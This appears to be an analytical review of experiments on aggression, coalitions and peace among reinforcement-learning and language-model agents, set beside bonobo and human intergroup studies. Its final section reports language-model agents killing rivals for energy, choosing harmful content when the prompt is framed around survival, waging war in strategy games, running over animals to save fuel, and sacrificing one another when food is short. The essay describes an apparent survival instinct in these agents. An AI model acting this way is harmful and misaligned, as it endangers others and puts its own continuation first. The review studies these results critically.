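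Teams can use force against each other even in a game without weapons. In another game that Baker and colleagues tried, two seekers earned points by eating 50 scattered food pellets, and three hiders lost points whenever they did. The researchers expected the hiders to build a wall around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and trap them there with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box to close the trap without shutting its partners in.

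This is coalitional aggression by the first section's definition, since the hiders jointly reduced their rivals' ability to act. It also fits Wrangham's idea that animals attack when they can do so at little risk, because the seekers couldn't resist. So the action set may determine the form aggression takes more than whether it occurs. The result only modestly supports claim 3, that learning agents do their harm in coalitions, because the designers had already given the three hiders a common score.

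### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two tried to take the flag from each other's base and carry it home, and the team with more captures after five minutes won. Players could also "tag" opponents, which worked much like the beam in Gathering: a tagged player dropped any flag it was carrying and reappeared at its own base after a delay.

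An agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because one result after thousands of actions was too little information to work out which actions had helped. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. The agents learned from these rewards. A slower process replaced agents that lost too often with copies of better ones and sometimes changed the copies' internal rewards.

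Over about 450,000 games, the relative weight on tagging an opponent doubled, as did the penalty when opponents captured a flag, while the weight on picking up the opponents' flag fell. Of these team experiments, this one comes closest to breeding a preference for attacking, because selection for winning made the agents value tagging opponents more for its own sake.

The design favoured this result to some extent. Every agent started with a positive reward for tagging, and each change raised or lowered it by 20%, so selection could make the reward larger or smaller but never negative. A larger reward was also useful to the agents because tagging accurately helped them win. When the researchers reduced the agents' tagging accuracy from 80% to about the human level of 48%, the agents won less often, though still more often than people did.

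The agents also became good teammates. A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of people, and agents could play alongside people they had never met. Midway through training they often followed a teammate around, but later they mostly stopped and spent more time defending their base.

Before each training game, the program drew four agents of similar skill and put them on the red and blue teams at random. An agent's partner in one game could be its opponent in the next, so the agents had no lasting group of outsiders to be hostile to.

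### Hundreds of agents under one controller

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023) used much larger teams in *Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition*. Each team could grow to 1,000 agents on the biggest map. In their game, Lux, two teams collect wood, coal and uranium and build cities. Workers and cities burn fuel at night and disappear if they run out. The team with more city tiles after 360 turns wins.

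No action in Lux directly harms another agent, and the only destructive one wears down roads. But workers can't enter a tile that an enemy occupies, and the agents learned to use this rule to block each other. Five or more workers would form a diagonal row and move back and forth together, and when one died, a nearby worker would fill the gap. The row protected the team's territory and limited where its opponents could go.

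In one game against a weaker team, the agents surrounded their opponents with cities and controlled every resource on the map by turn 120. A team cut off from resources can't gather more fuel, so its cities may not survive the night. Agents can therefore eliminate their rivals by depriving them of resources, as in Oasis.

The teams were much more careful with their own supplies. They left trees standing so that the wood would grow back, built cities nearby to protect the trees, and then cut everything down just before the end of the game. Sometimes they collected more than five times as much wood as the map had held at the start. By contrast, the twelve selfish agents in Harvest stripped their orchard.

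Chen and colleagues describe these strategies as the product of individual decisions without an explicit mechanism for coordination. That overstates the units' independence, because a single network saw the whole map and chose the moves of every worker and city on a team. Such a team is more like one player controlling many pieces than a group whose members decide to cooperate. When the researchers let workers decide separately, with a partly shared reward, the workers learned only basic local cooperation, and the centrally controlled team beat them in 98% of games.

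### Teams that don't have to be enemies

Teams can also play a game in which everyone could do well. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) divided 30 agents into equal teams that shared their rewards and had them play the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. An agent that cooperated lost c, and its partner gained b. An agent could see which team its partner belonged to, but not which member it was.

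Suppose first that an agent has to choose before it knows its partner's team. Let ν be the chance that the partner is a teammate. Cooperating with a teammate raises the agent's reward by (b − c)/2, while cooperating with an outsider costs its side c. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile when

ν(b − c)/2 ≥ (1 − ν)c, or equivalently ν ≥ 2c/(b + c).

When c is 1, the partner must be a teammate at least 67% of the time if b is 2, 33% if b is 5 and 18% if b is 10. With five teams of six, the partner was a teammate 20% of the time.

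But the agents could see their partner's team, so the most rewarding choice in any single round was to cooperate with teammates and defect against outsiders, however large b was. The agents learned to do this when b was 2, but when b was 5 they learned to cooperate with everyone, even though defecting against an outsider would still have saved their team a point.

This is a problem for claim 4, that groups target outsiders as outsiders. The agents could see group labels and had a reason to discriminate, but they didn't. Radke and colleagues compare this to people who extend cooperation from their relatives to other groups. Alternatively, the agents may have failed to learn what was best for them. Each agent's reward was the average of six results, so saving 1 point raised it by only a sixth of a point, which is easy to miss when teammates' results vary by several points. The agents may also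 have applied habits learned with teammates to outsiders. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

Radke and colleagues also tested six agents in Cleanup, where apples grow only if some agents clean a river. Independent agents earned little because most waited for others to clean. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than a single group in which all six shared their rewards. The single group usually had four agents cleaning and only two picking apples, while the separate teams usually needed just two cleaners, which left four agents free to pick. The arrangement wasn't entirely fair, since with three teams, one tended to rely on the others to clean.

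The agents in this version of Cleanup had a beam for punishing each other but rarely used it, so having separate teams and a means of attack wasn't enough to produce much fighting. One possible reason is that outsiders were useful, because anyone who cleaned the river made apples grow for every team.

### Tribes that can't attack

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), tribes affected how well agents shared a scarce resource, though no fighting was involved. Seven small language models competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. In each round, an agent either tried to use the resource or held back. If there was room for everyone who tried, each of them gained a point and those who held back lost one. If too many tried, each of them lost a point and those who held back gained one.

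Johnson varied how scarce the resource was, whether the models differed, whether each agent learned, and whether the agents formed tribes. Learning adjusted a single number that determined how far an agent followed or went against its model's forecast of demand, but left the language model itself unchanged. A separate program put agents with similar numbers into tribes and let them switch when their loyalty fell. Tribe membership was therefore emergent, but Johnson had built in the tendency to form tribes.

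When there was room for two agents, tribes reduced the share of overloaded rounds by 11.9 percentage points compared with the same learners without tribes. When there was room for most of the agents, tribes made overload slightly more common. The increase was larger, at 8.9 points, in a test with 15 agents and room for ten.

This is mostly because the variance in demand from a block of agents that always acts together grows with the square of the block's size. Seven agents acting as one contribute 7² = 49, while Johnson's agents, which usually split into two tribes of three and a loner, contribute 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. Splitting up a large herd therefore reduces the surges that overload a scarce resource. When the resource is plentiful, though, agents that act more independently use it more smoothly than tribes do.

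Tribes were still worse under scarcity than Johnson's simplest system, in which identical agents tried for the resource at random. But that comparison isn't quite fair, because Johnson set the random agents' chance of trying so that it matched the capacity, which the other agents didn't know.

Some members of tribes also did very well when only one agent could use the resource. They won about 84% of rounds even though 91.5% of rounds were overloaded, because the agents that stay away win an overloaded round. The agents could only try to use the resource or hold back, so the experiment can't show whether tribes under scarcity would attack each other. It does show that groups can make competition less damaging by breaking up a larger herd.

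### Hostility built in from the start

Volkmer and Alsabah (2022), in *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior*, gave agents the ability to attack and an initial dislike of outsiders. Two groups started at opposite ends of a map, with food between them. Every agent scored each agent it knew from −1 to 1. Scores for members of its own group started positive, while scores for outsiders started at about −0.9 in one scenario and −0.5 in another. Attacking an agent with a low score reduced the attacker's sense of belonging less than attacking one with a high score.

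When there was only one group, its members attacked each other early on and then mostly stopped. Adding a hostile second group redirected much of the fighting towards outsiders. It also increased the number of friendly ties within each group, partly because agents moved around more and met more of their own side.

Even so, the two groups mostly lived side by side without fighting. Most conflict involved a few agents and typically broke out when one that felt insecure or incompetent met an outsider. Friendly contact between the groups developed in four of the nine runs that started at −0.9 and in all nine that started at −0.5. It usually began when a lonely agent could find nobody from its own group nearby.

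These agents learned only in a narrow sense. They remembered where they had found food, revised their opinions of each other, and updated how well they expected each plan to work. But Volkmer and Alsabah wrote the plans themselves and left reinforcement learning to future work. They also programmed old impressions to fade, which partly explains why the hostility didn't last. The simulation therefore can't show that competition creates hostile groups, but it suggests that even strong built-in dislike need not lead to constant fighting when agents also need food, safety and company.

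### Outsiders or just opponents?

In hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag, every outsider is an opponent, so an agent that attacks outsiders because they are outsiders behaves the same as one that attacks whoever keeps it from a higher score. The little evidence that distinguishes these explanations supports the second. In the main hide-and-seek experiments, the same network played both hiders and seekers, so it learned to work against whichever side it wasn't on. The Capture the Flag agents changed partners and opponents from game to game. Radke's agents stopped treating outsiders differently when cooperation became more valuable.

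The best evidence that competitive training breeds intergroup aggression is the growing reward for tagging in Capture the Flag, which made tagging opponents rewarding in itself. But an opponent was whoever was on the other team in that five-minute match. The agents learned a preference for beating the other team, which is quite different from hostility toward a particular group.

A better test would keep the same agents on the red and blue teams throughout training, then change the scoring so that both teams benefit from every captured flag. Agents that follow the score should learn to stop tagging the other team. If tagging lasted longer than other habits that no longer earned points, the group label would be part of the cause. These experiments provide good evidence that a shared score produces teamwork against opponents, but because none of them includes such a test, they provide almost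 no evidence for claim 4.

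## Exchange, rank and avoidance as alternatives to fighting

Two groups can live without fighting because they trade, because they keep apart, or because one is too frightened of the other to resist. In *The evolution of peace*, Glowacki (2024) counts only the trading groups as peaceful. He defines peace as a state in which groups keep dealing with each other, violence is rare and unexpected, and good relations don't rest on a threat of violence. The Copper Inuit had no wars, but 500 miles of barren coast separated them from their nearest neighbours. The Semai of Malaysia are famous for their non-violence, but stronger farming peoples surround them, and they teach their children to fear strangers.

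### What peace between groups requires

Glowacki argues that in small societies without strong leaders, raiders often gain status or loot at little risk to themselves, but the raid harms their whole group. The victims' relatives may take revenge on any member of the group, trade shrinks, and people abandon good land near the border. Most members would therefore be better off with peace, but a single raider can end it. Suppose each of 50 men has a 1% chance of starting a raid in any month. The chance of no raids is 61% for one month and about 1 in 400 for a year.

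Glowacki's first condition for peace is an ability to tolerate strangers, which he thinks chimpanzees lack. People must also gain something from contact, such as stone for tools or access to water in a drought. They need norms against attacking outsiders, and they have to enforce these within their own group. Among the Daasanach of Ethiopia, for example, about 150 young men once planned an attack, and the older age groups beat the youngest of them with sticks until they gave up the plan. When someone does attack, the two groups need a way to settle the matter, often with compensation and a mediator. All this assumes that the groups will meet again, since otherwise they have little to gain from peace.

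The conditions are hard to meet. The Daasanach and their neighbours the Hamar held three peace meetings in August and early September 2011, with government officials present. On 17 September, while the two groups were watering their cattle together, a Daasanach man shot and killed a Hamar man. A week later, five Hamar youths killed a young Daasanach herder in revenge.

Glowacki thinks human groups have cooperated with each other for at least 300,000 years but could make peace only in the last 100,000 or so, once they had the social structures to enforce norms. His evidence for early cooperation is that people moved stone as far as 166 km, well beyond the likely range of one band. The date for peace is more speculative, because norms leave few traces. He adds that the same structures let people organise larger wars.

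Some of Glowacki's critics think he makes peace sound harder than it is. Imada and Mifune, in *Experimental evidence suggests intergroup relations are, by default, neutral rather aggressive*, object that his game leaves out the option of doing nothing. *The roots of peace* (2024) points out that other animals gather peacefully where food isn't worth defending. The learning agents in Gathering also shot less when apples were plentiful. But Glowacki could fairly reply that neither leaving each other alone nor feeding side by side is peace in his sense.

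### Bonobos that meet their neighbours

Bonobos are more peaceful than chimpanzees. At Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo, two bonobo communities, Ekalakala and Kokoalongo, often travel and feed together. Zimmer (2023) reported in the New York Times that they once stayed together for two weeks, although researchers found no young with parents from both communities.

In *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos*, Samuni and Surbeck (2023) examined how the two communities groomed, shared food and formed alliances. According to Science News Explores' *Bonobos cooperate across social groups*, 10% of the grooming, 6% of the shared food and 16% of the alliances involved members of both communities. Only one in seven bonobos that shared food with the other group got any back, so direct repayment doesn't explain the sharing. Bonobos that cooperated within their own group sought out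 good cooperators in the other. A few such individuals linked the groups, and the Harvard Gazette's *Bonobos offer insight into evolution of cooperation* (2023) compares them to ambassadors.

These alliances were joint attacks on other bonobos. Cheng, Samuni and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos*, recorded 63 attacks by members of both communities acting together, 49 of them on males. They also recorded 141 joint attacks during meetings by members of a single community, 108 of them on outsiders. Just over half of all joint attacks during meetings were therefore by members of one community on members of the other.

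Per hour of observation, coalitions within a bonobo community were more than three times as common during meetings with outsiders than at other times. Cheng and colleagues write that bonobos formed fewer coalitions when outsiders were present, but their test measured how likely each individual was to join one. Bonobos do seem to lack collective defence. A male bonobo joined on average 4% of his community's joint attacks during meetings, whereas about 85% of male chimpanzees at two well-studied sites take part in border patrols and clashes with neighbours.

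Meetings can also be dangerous. Glowacki cites a count of 92 meetings at Kokolopori, of which 34% included physical aggression and 15% left at least one bonobo injured. In *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos*, Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues (2026) describe how four females and a male from Kokoalongo attacked an Ekalakala mother in August 2024. Other Kokoalongo bonobos were soon carrying her 52-day-old infant, which died the next day. Nobody saw the attackers target the infant, and Gareta García and colleagues think its death was a by-product. It is the first documented death of this kind in bonobos. The communities nested near each other on the evening of the attack and met again the next day, so the attack didn't set off revenge like that after the shooting at the watering hole.

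Frequent meetings may reduce fighting between bonobo groups. Outsiders were present for about 16% of the hours that Cheng and colleagues observed. At LuiKotale, another site, *Food Sharing across Borders* reports only one to three meetings a year, and later observers there saw large joint attacks in 47% of meetings. But groups may meet less often because they fight. Bonobos also meet more often when food is abundant, which gives them less to fight over.

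### Trading around a campfire

Experimenters can vary how much agents gain from contact separately from how often they meet. Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put four agents in a grid with fruit on one side and greens on the other. An agent earned 0.1 points per step for eating one kind of food and 1 point per step for eating both. It could move, pick up food and put down half a unit at a time. At night it lost up to 10 points a step unless it stayed near a campfire in the middle, so it had time to gather only one kind of food a day.

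Garbus and Pollack's environment had a fire, two foods and an action for putting food down, but no built-in way to trade. After about 10,000 rounds of training, the agents had learned to forage by day and wait at the fire by night. They did little else at the fire for another 45,000 rounds, and then they began to trade. Two agents would stand a square apart, each put down half a unit of food, swap places and pick up what the other had left.

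According to Garbus and Pollack's figures, each partner in a swap gains about 4.5 points, while an agent that gives food and gets nothing back loses 0.5. An agent that took food without giving any would gain about 5. In the first section's terms, R is 4.5, S is −0.5, T is 5 and P is 0. These payoffs make a mild prisoner's dilemma because greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) are each worth half a point, while mutual cooperation (R − P) is worth nine times as much.

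The agents still guarded against cheating. When the researchers took control of an agent and made it cheat, its partner took back its own offer every time. Third parties were harder to stop, and the researchers stole food from seven of the eight pairs.

In one of the five main runs, two agents settled on the same fruit patch, which left three agents to trade among themselves. One of them, pink, dropped some greens for orange each night and then traded with blue while orange collected them. When the researchers stopped pink from leaving this food, orange interfered with the trade. Garbus and Pollack compare the arrangement to tolerated theft, in which an animal gives up food because it isn't worth defending. It also resembles protection money, because pink gave up food to avoid interference. Orange could lower the others' rewards in this way even though the agents had no weapon.

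Gains from contact weren't enough to produce trade. Without the night penalty, agents carrying different foods often came near each other but didn't swap, even after ten days of training. With a weak penalty, they stayed out to gather both foods themselves and earned less in total than agents facing a severe penalty. The campfire seems to have mattered because it kept the same agents together when they had no better option.

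### When a fight is too dangerous

Trade requires each side to have something that the other wants. To model two animals that want the same piece of food, biologists often use a game called Hawk–Dove, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. In the game, the food is worth V, and each animal either attacks or yields.

- If one attacks and the other yields, the attacker gets V and the other gets nothing.
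- If both yield, each gets V/2 on average.
- If both attack, each has an even chance of winning V or suffering an injury that costs C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average.

Suppose that a share p of the population attacks. Attacking then earns

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V,

and yielding earns (1 − p)V/2. The difference between them is (V − pC)/2. Attacking is the better choice while p is below V/C and the worse choice above it, so the population settles at p = V/C. If C is smaller than V, everyone attacks.

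A more serious injury lowers the point at which attacking stops being worthwhile. The table gives the results when V is 4.

| Cost of injury (C) | Share that attacks | Meetings that end in a fight | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 80% | 64% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 40% | 16% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20% | 4% | 1.6 |

Raising C from 5 to 20 makes each fight four times as harmful, but the animals do better on average because fights become much rarer. This applies only when both sides face the danger, which is not the case when a party of chimpanzees attacks a lone neighbour.

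Animals can avoid fights altogether if they have a rule about who yields. When V is 4, the animal that yields gets 0 and the other gets 4, so the average is 2, higher than in any row of the table. Learning agents can reach such a rule without communicating. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents to cross a 64 × 64 grid on intersecting paths. Each agent received a reward for reaching the far side, a small penalty for every step and a large penalty for a collision.

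The two agents started in symmetrical positions, but the one that happened to find the reward first learned to go straight across, while the other learned to step aside or wait. Reddi and Vinnicombe call the first agent's strategy aggressive, although it only causes a short delay. Two separate learners end up in opposite roles in Chicken for much the same reason.

### Rank without strength

*Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of contest to groups of six. In its environment, Chicken Coop, the program pairs the agents at random each episode, and each agent sees only which opponent it faces. An agent that attacks a yielding opponent gets 5 points, and the opponent loses 2. If both yield, they get nothing. If both attack, each loses 10.

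The researchers trained 300 populations of agents with an ordinary learning algorithm and no reward for rank. In every population, each pair of agents settled on which one attacked and which one yielded. The populations arrived at 248 different hierarchies, only 17 of which contained a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. All the agents had the same abilities, so their ranks came from chance events early in training.

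If the agents couldn't tell each other apart and all attacked at the equilibrium rate, each would attack 38% of the time and lose an average of 0.77 points per meeting. In a strict hierarchy, they gain an average of 1.5. The top agent gains 5 per meeting and the fifth-ranked loses an average of 0.6, so five of the six do better than they would without a hierarchy. The lowest-ranked agent does worse, losing 2 every time.

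The game is designed so that rank is more productive than equality, because an attacker and a yielder earn 3 points between them while two agents that both yield earn nothing. Rachum and colleagues did show that the hierarchy also depends on recognition, since it weakened the more often they replaced the opponent's identity with a random one. They found similar patterns of ties between ranks in mice, but this is weak evidence because they had picked the learning rate that gave the closest match.

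A hierarchy could persist after most of its members were replaced. When the researchers put two trained agents in a population with four untrained ones, the newcomers reproduced the old order among themselves with a median accuracy of 80%, against 50% expected by chance. A newcomer in a low-ranking position meets two opponents that always attack it, and it probably then yields to the other newcomers out of habit. If a newcomer attacks an agent that ranks above it, both lose 10 points, so each trained agent enforces its part of the order by behaving as before.

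### Leaving bad partners and compensating victims

An agent that can refuse to deal with another has less need to fight it or submit to it. Partner choice helped cooperative preferences spread in Wang and Wu's evolutionary model. Ren and Zeng (2024) tested it in learning agents in *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They arranged 900 agents in a grid, each with four neighbours. At every step, each agent chose which neighbours to play with and whether to cooperate with all of them or defect against all of them. A pair played only if both agreed. Two cooperators earned 1 point each, a defector earned b points from a cooperator, and every other payoff was zero.

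Almost all the agents cooperated when b was 1.2 or less, but the share fell from 98.7% at 1.20 to 29.4% at 1.26. In a comparison model where agents copied successful neighbours and couldn't refuse to play, only 54% cooperated even at 1.1. The agents had learned whom to avoid. Early in training, neighbouring cooperators played each other up to 77% of the time, while neighbouring defectors did so only 45% of the time. Memory also helped, since agents that saw four past rounds kept cooperating when b rose from 1.20 to 1.22, while cooperation among those that saw only the latest round fell from 64% to 19%.

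A cooperator in this game gains nothing by refusing to play with a defector, because being exploited and not playing both earn zero, but refusing does deprive the defector of b. Ren and Zeng also built in some social learning by having each agent compare its payoff with what the alternative action earned across the population. The preference for cooperators therefore emerged from a richer signal than an agent's own reward.

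Agents that can't leave might instead compensate each other. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* introduces a method called DRIVE, in which agents exchange part of their rewards:

1. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours what it earned.
2. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own recent average and that figure.
3. The program adjusts both agents' rewards by the difference.

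Suppose that two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each, but when one agent defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. DRIVE swaps the 0 and the −3. Against a cooperator, an agent now earns −1 by cooperating and −3 by defecting, and against a defector, it earns 0 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperating is therefore always the better choice.

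The swap works at any scale of reward, unlike an older method, MATE, in which agents exchange a fixed amount of reward. In this example, that amount has to be at least 1 point, and it would have to be at least 10 if all rewards grew tenfold. The researchers tested both methods in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in a coin-collecting game for two or four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. With constant rewards, both produced high cooperation. When the rewards grew, shrank, jumped or oscillated during training, DRIVE kept agents cooperating, apart from brief dips when the rewards oscillated close to zero. MATE did so only in Harvest with steadily growing rewards.

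DRIVE resembles the compensation that ends feuds, but the agents didn't invent it and can't refuse the penalty. In Glowacki's account, much of the difficulty of making peace is getting offenders to pay and victims to accept, and in DRIVE the program does both. The method also depends on agents taking part and reporting honestly. If none took part, they would go back to defecting, and an agent that gave false replies could penalize others that had done nothing wrong.

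### Would it work between groups?

Most of these arrangements depend on agents recognising individuals. The traders at the campfire could see which agent was which, and when the researchers kept the traders' usual partners away, many pairs of strangers exchanged nothing. Ren and Zeng's agents judged each neighbour by its own record. That is evidence against claim 4, that groups come to target outsiders because they are outsiders, but only in a setting without group labels.

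Chicken Coop suggests that if agents could see only a label, with half of them red and half blue, a rule that red attacks and blue yields would prevent fights between the colours as effectively as individual ranks do. Blue agents would then lose points at every meeting with a red agent because of their colour, even if no red agent aimed to harm them. This is a prediction, since Rachum and colleagues never gave their agents colours. It implies that a mechanism that keeps order between individuals could also produce lasting domination between groups.

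None of the experiments includes the restraint that Glowacki considers essential, in which members of a group stop one another from attacking outsiders. DRIVE comes closest, but it penalises only the agent that did the harm. Human groups often hold the offender's relatives liable, which gives the relatives a reason to restrain him. Experimenters could copy this by penalising a whole team for one member's attack.

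The hierarchies in Chicken Coop are settled coercion rather than peace by Glowacki's definition, because subordinates yield only to avoid losing 10 points. The Semai are in a similar position. One man told an anthropologist, "If we had weapons, we'd drive the Malays off our land." The campfire traders are nearer to peace, but they had no means of attack, so nobody knows whether they would have robbed each other instead of trading if they could.

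Experimenters could test how far a hierarchy depends on the threat of a fight by reducing the penalty for fighting from 10 points to 1 after the ranks have formed. An agent would then lose more points by yielding to an attacker than by fighting back. If the subordinates soon began to resist, the threat had been making them yield. If they kept yielding, the experimenters would still have to check whether they had fought often enough since the change to learn that the penalty was smaller.

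## Language-model agents facing scarcity and group labels

Most of the agents discussed so far began by acting at random, so if they attacked each other, they had learned to do so in the game. Agents built on large language models start with a model that has already learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing, including war stories, survival dramas and accounts of famous psychology experiments. Developers have usually trained the model further to be helpful and avoid harm. In most of the experiments below, the model doesn't change, and the agent adapts only through the text in its prompt, such as a record of earlier rounds.

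When a language-model agent kills a rival for food, it may be reproducing what people in its training text do when food runs out. If so, the attack is poor evidence for claim 2, that learning agents discover that aggression brings rewards. An agent that responds to incentives should attack less when attacking no longer brings rewards, even if the prompt is dramatic, while one that imitates familiar text should behave differently when the prompt is reworded, even if the rewards stay the same.

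### Two agents and no food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents in a world modelled on Sugarscape, a simulation of simple agents competing for resources on a grid. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying put used 1. An energy source supplied 50, and an agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could send messages, reproduce, give energy away, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The agents' prompt contained these rules but no goal, not even survival.

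In long simulations with up to 60 agents, GPT-4o agents often shared energy and occasionally attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly tried to reproduce. To test extreme scarcity, the researchers placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food. They then repeated the test with one sentence added to the prompt, telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked with the "game" sentence | Shared energy, without the sentence |
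|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |

Each model was apparently tested only six times per prompt, because every percentage is a multiple of one sixth and the reported variation in sharing also fits six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference that large would still arise by chance about 8% of the time. A model that attacks a quarter of the time would also have an 18% chance of never attacking in six trials. The evidence that the two Claude models are peaceful is somewhat better, because neither attacked under either prompt, for a total of 24 trials.

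Masumori and Ikegami's table doesn't support their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the larger models, never attacked.

The benefit of an attack is also unclear. An agent that stayed put would live for about 20 steps, and taking its neighbour's energy could add about 20 more. But the world contained no food, so the attacker would still starve. In many trials the two agents searched for food together until both died.

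### An instinct or a familiar story?

Masumori and Ikegami attribute these attacks to a survival instinct that the models absorbed from human writing. They also asked agents to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of lethal poison. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but did so in only a third of trials when it had to cross the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the same drop, yet it never attacked anyone and usually gave energy away, so a model that avoids death is not necessarily willing to kill to survive.

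The researchers suggest that GPT-4o attacked less when an extra sentence called the scenario a "game" because its other attacks reflected a real survival instinct. But the sentence changed no rule or payoff, so any effect came from its wording, which fits imitation at least as well. The prompt also drew attention to violence. Its rules let agents "attack and kill" others for their energy, and every reply had a line for naming a target. Milder wording gave similar results in preliminary trials, so the word "kill" probably wasn't responsible. The line for naming a target may still have suggested that attacks were expected.

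*MemeEconomy* (2026) separates wording from incentives more clearly. Its agents chose content for a simulated market, and the most harmful content always had a lower expected payoff because the market sometimes removed it, a risk the prompt disclosed. Yet when the prompt described a desperate struggle to survive, GPT-5.1 chose the most harmful content 21.7 percentage points more often, and Gemini 3 Flash 18.7 points. The change appeared in the first round, before the agents had any results to learn from.

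Neither learning nor a correct calculation of the payoffs can explain that change. The models may have imitated desperate people, or treated the prompt as a cue to play ruthlessly. The experiment shows that talk of survival can increase models' harmful behaviour even when it doesn't improve their payoff. It doesn't show how often these models would kill for food, because producing harmful content is not the same as attacking a rival.

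### Newer models

GPT-4o is an old model, and models from different years can behave very differently. In *HarvestBench* (2026), models controlled a vehicle and could save fuel by driving over animals. GPT-4o mini killed 98.8% of the animals, while GPT-5.6 Terra killed 0.4%. Yet GPT-4o mini never attacked its neighbour in the trials without food, so a model that shows restraint in one test may not show it in another. Prompts also mattered in *HarvestBench*, where adding four points about driving after the moral instructions raised the kill rates of middle-ranking models by 15 to 35 percentage points.

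Newer models are not always peaceful either. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports 320 games that could end in war, 20 for each of four models in each of four conditions.

| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 65% |
| More actors | 81.3% |
| Agents know that the game lasts 10 periods | 100% |
| Agents can communicate | 42.5% |

GPT-5 went to war in 96.3% of its games, Gemini in 85%, GPT-5 Mini in 75% and Claude Sonnet in 32.5%. Sonnet went to war in all 20 games with a known end, in six of the games with more actors, and in none of the games in the other two conditions. A model can therefore avoid war entirely in one setting and fight in every game in another.

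The models evidently respond to incentives in these games. If players know which period is the last, they have no future cooperation to protect in that period. They may then expect war at the end and see less reason to keep the peace earlier. The models could be working this out or recalling it from game theory textbooks, which explain it at length, but in either case they didn't learn it by losing wars.

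Two other recent experiments put newer agents under pressure to survive. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and voted on laws they wrote as computer code. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the chance of all five surviving by 22.5 percentage points, but it gave no such advantage when scarcity was fatal. Agents sacrificed one another and sometimes themselves, while expressing ethical concerns. How readily they did so depended on the scarcity and a single sentence of framing. They were much less inclined to exile anyone if the community had reserves.

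That last result is better evidence than the two-agent trials that scarcity matters, because the reserves changed the agents' actual prospects. If several agents agree to exile a member of their group to save food, they commit coalitional aggression, as claim 3 predicts. But the designers supplied the voting system that lets them coordinate.

In *The Energy Society* (2026), an agent uses energy for every word it generates and shuts down when its energy runs out. When the researchers changed the setting from competitive to cooperative, agents began to donate energy to restart others, and some shut themselves down by doing so. Agents faced shutdown in both settings, so the threat doesn't by itself make language-model agents selfish.

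### Pre-emptive killing among selfish agents

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a society of prehistoric hunter-gatherers who could hunt, collect plants, share food, rob and fight. Each run began with eight agents, two of each moral type. Selfish agents cared only about themselves but still had children. Kin-focused agents cared about relatives, reciprocal agents about those who showed similar concern for others, and universal agents about everyone. Children inherited their parent's type. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps.

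| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden moral types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When food was scarce, a few agents killed others. Selfish agents pre-emptively attacked other selfish agents, reasoning that these rivals would never share food and might threaten their lives. Kin-focused agents also attacked selfish agents pre-emptively. Zhou and colleagues describe the killings as rare, which is notable because fighting was fairly safe. The victim of a failed attack retaliated only if it decided to, whereas prey automatically struck back after a failed hunt.

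The killings among selfish agents are almost the reverse of what claim 4 predicts, because the victims belonged to the attackers' own type. The attacks by kin-focused agents did depend on the victims' category, but that category was far from arbitrary, since the label "selfish" indicated how a victim was likely to behave. Attacking a selfish agent is therefore more like attacking a known thief than a stranger from another village.

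The researchers assigned the agents' moral types in the prompts, so scarcity didn't make the agents selfish either. Another model inferred an agent's type from its actions with 89% accuracy, so the agents mostly acted out their assigned types. The experiment shows how GPT-5-mini plays a selfish character who is short of food. The comparison between settings is also weak, because one different outcome among four runs changes a survival rate by 25 percentage points.

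### Coalitions in a lasting world

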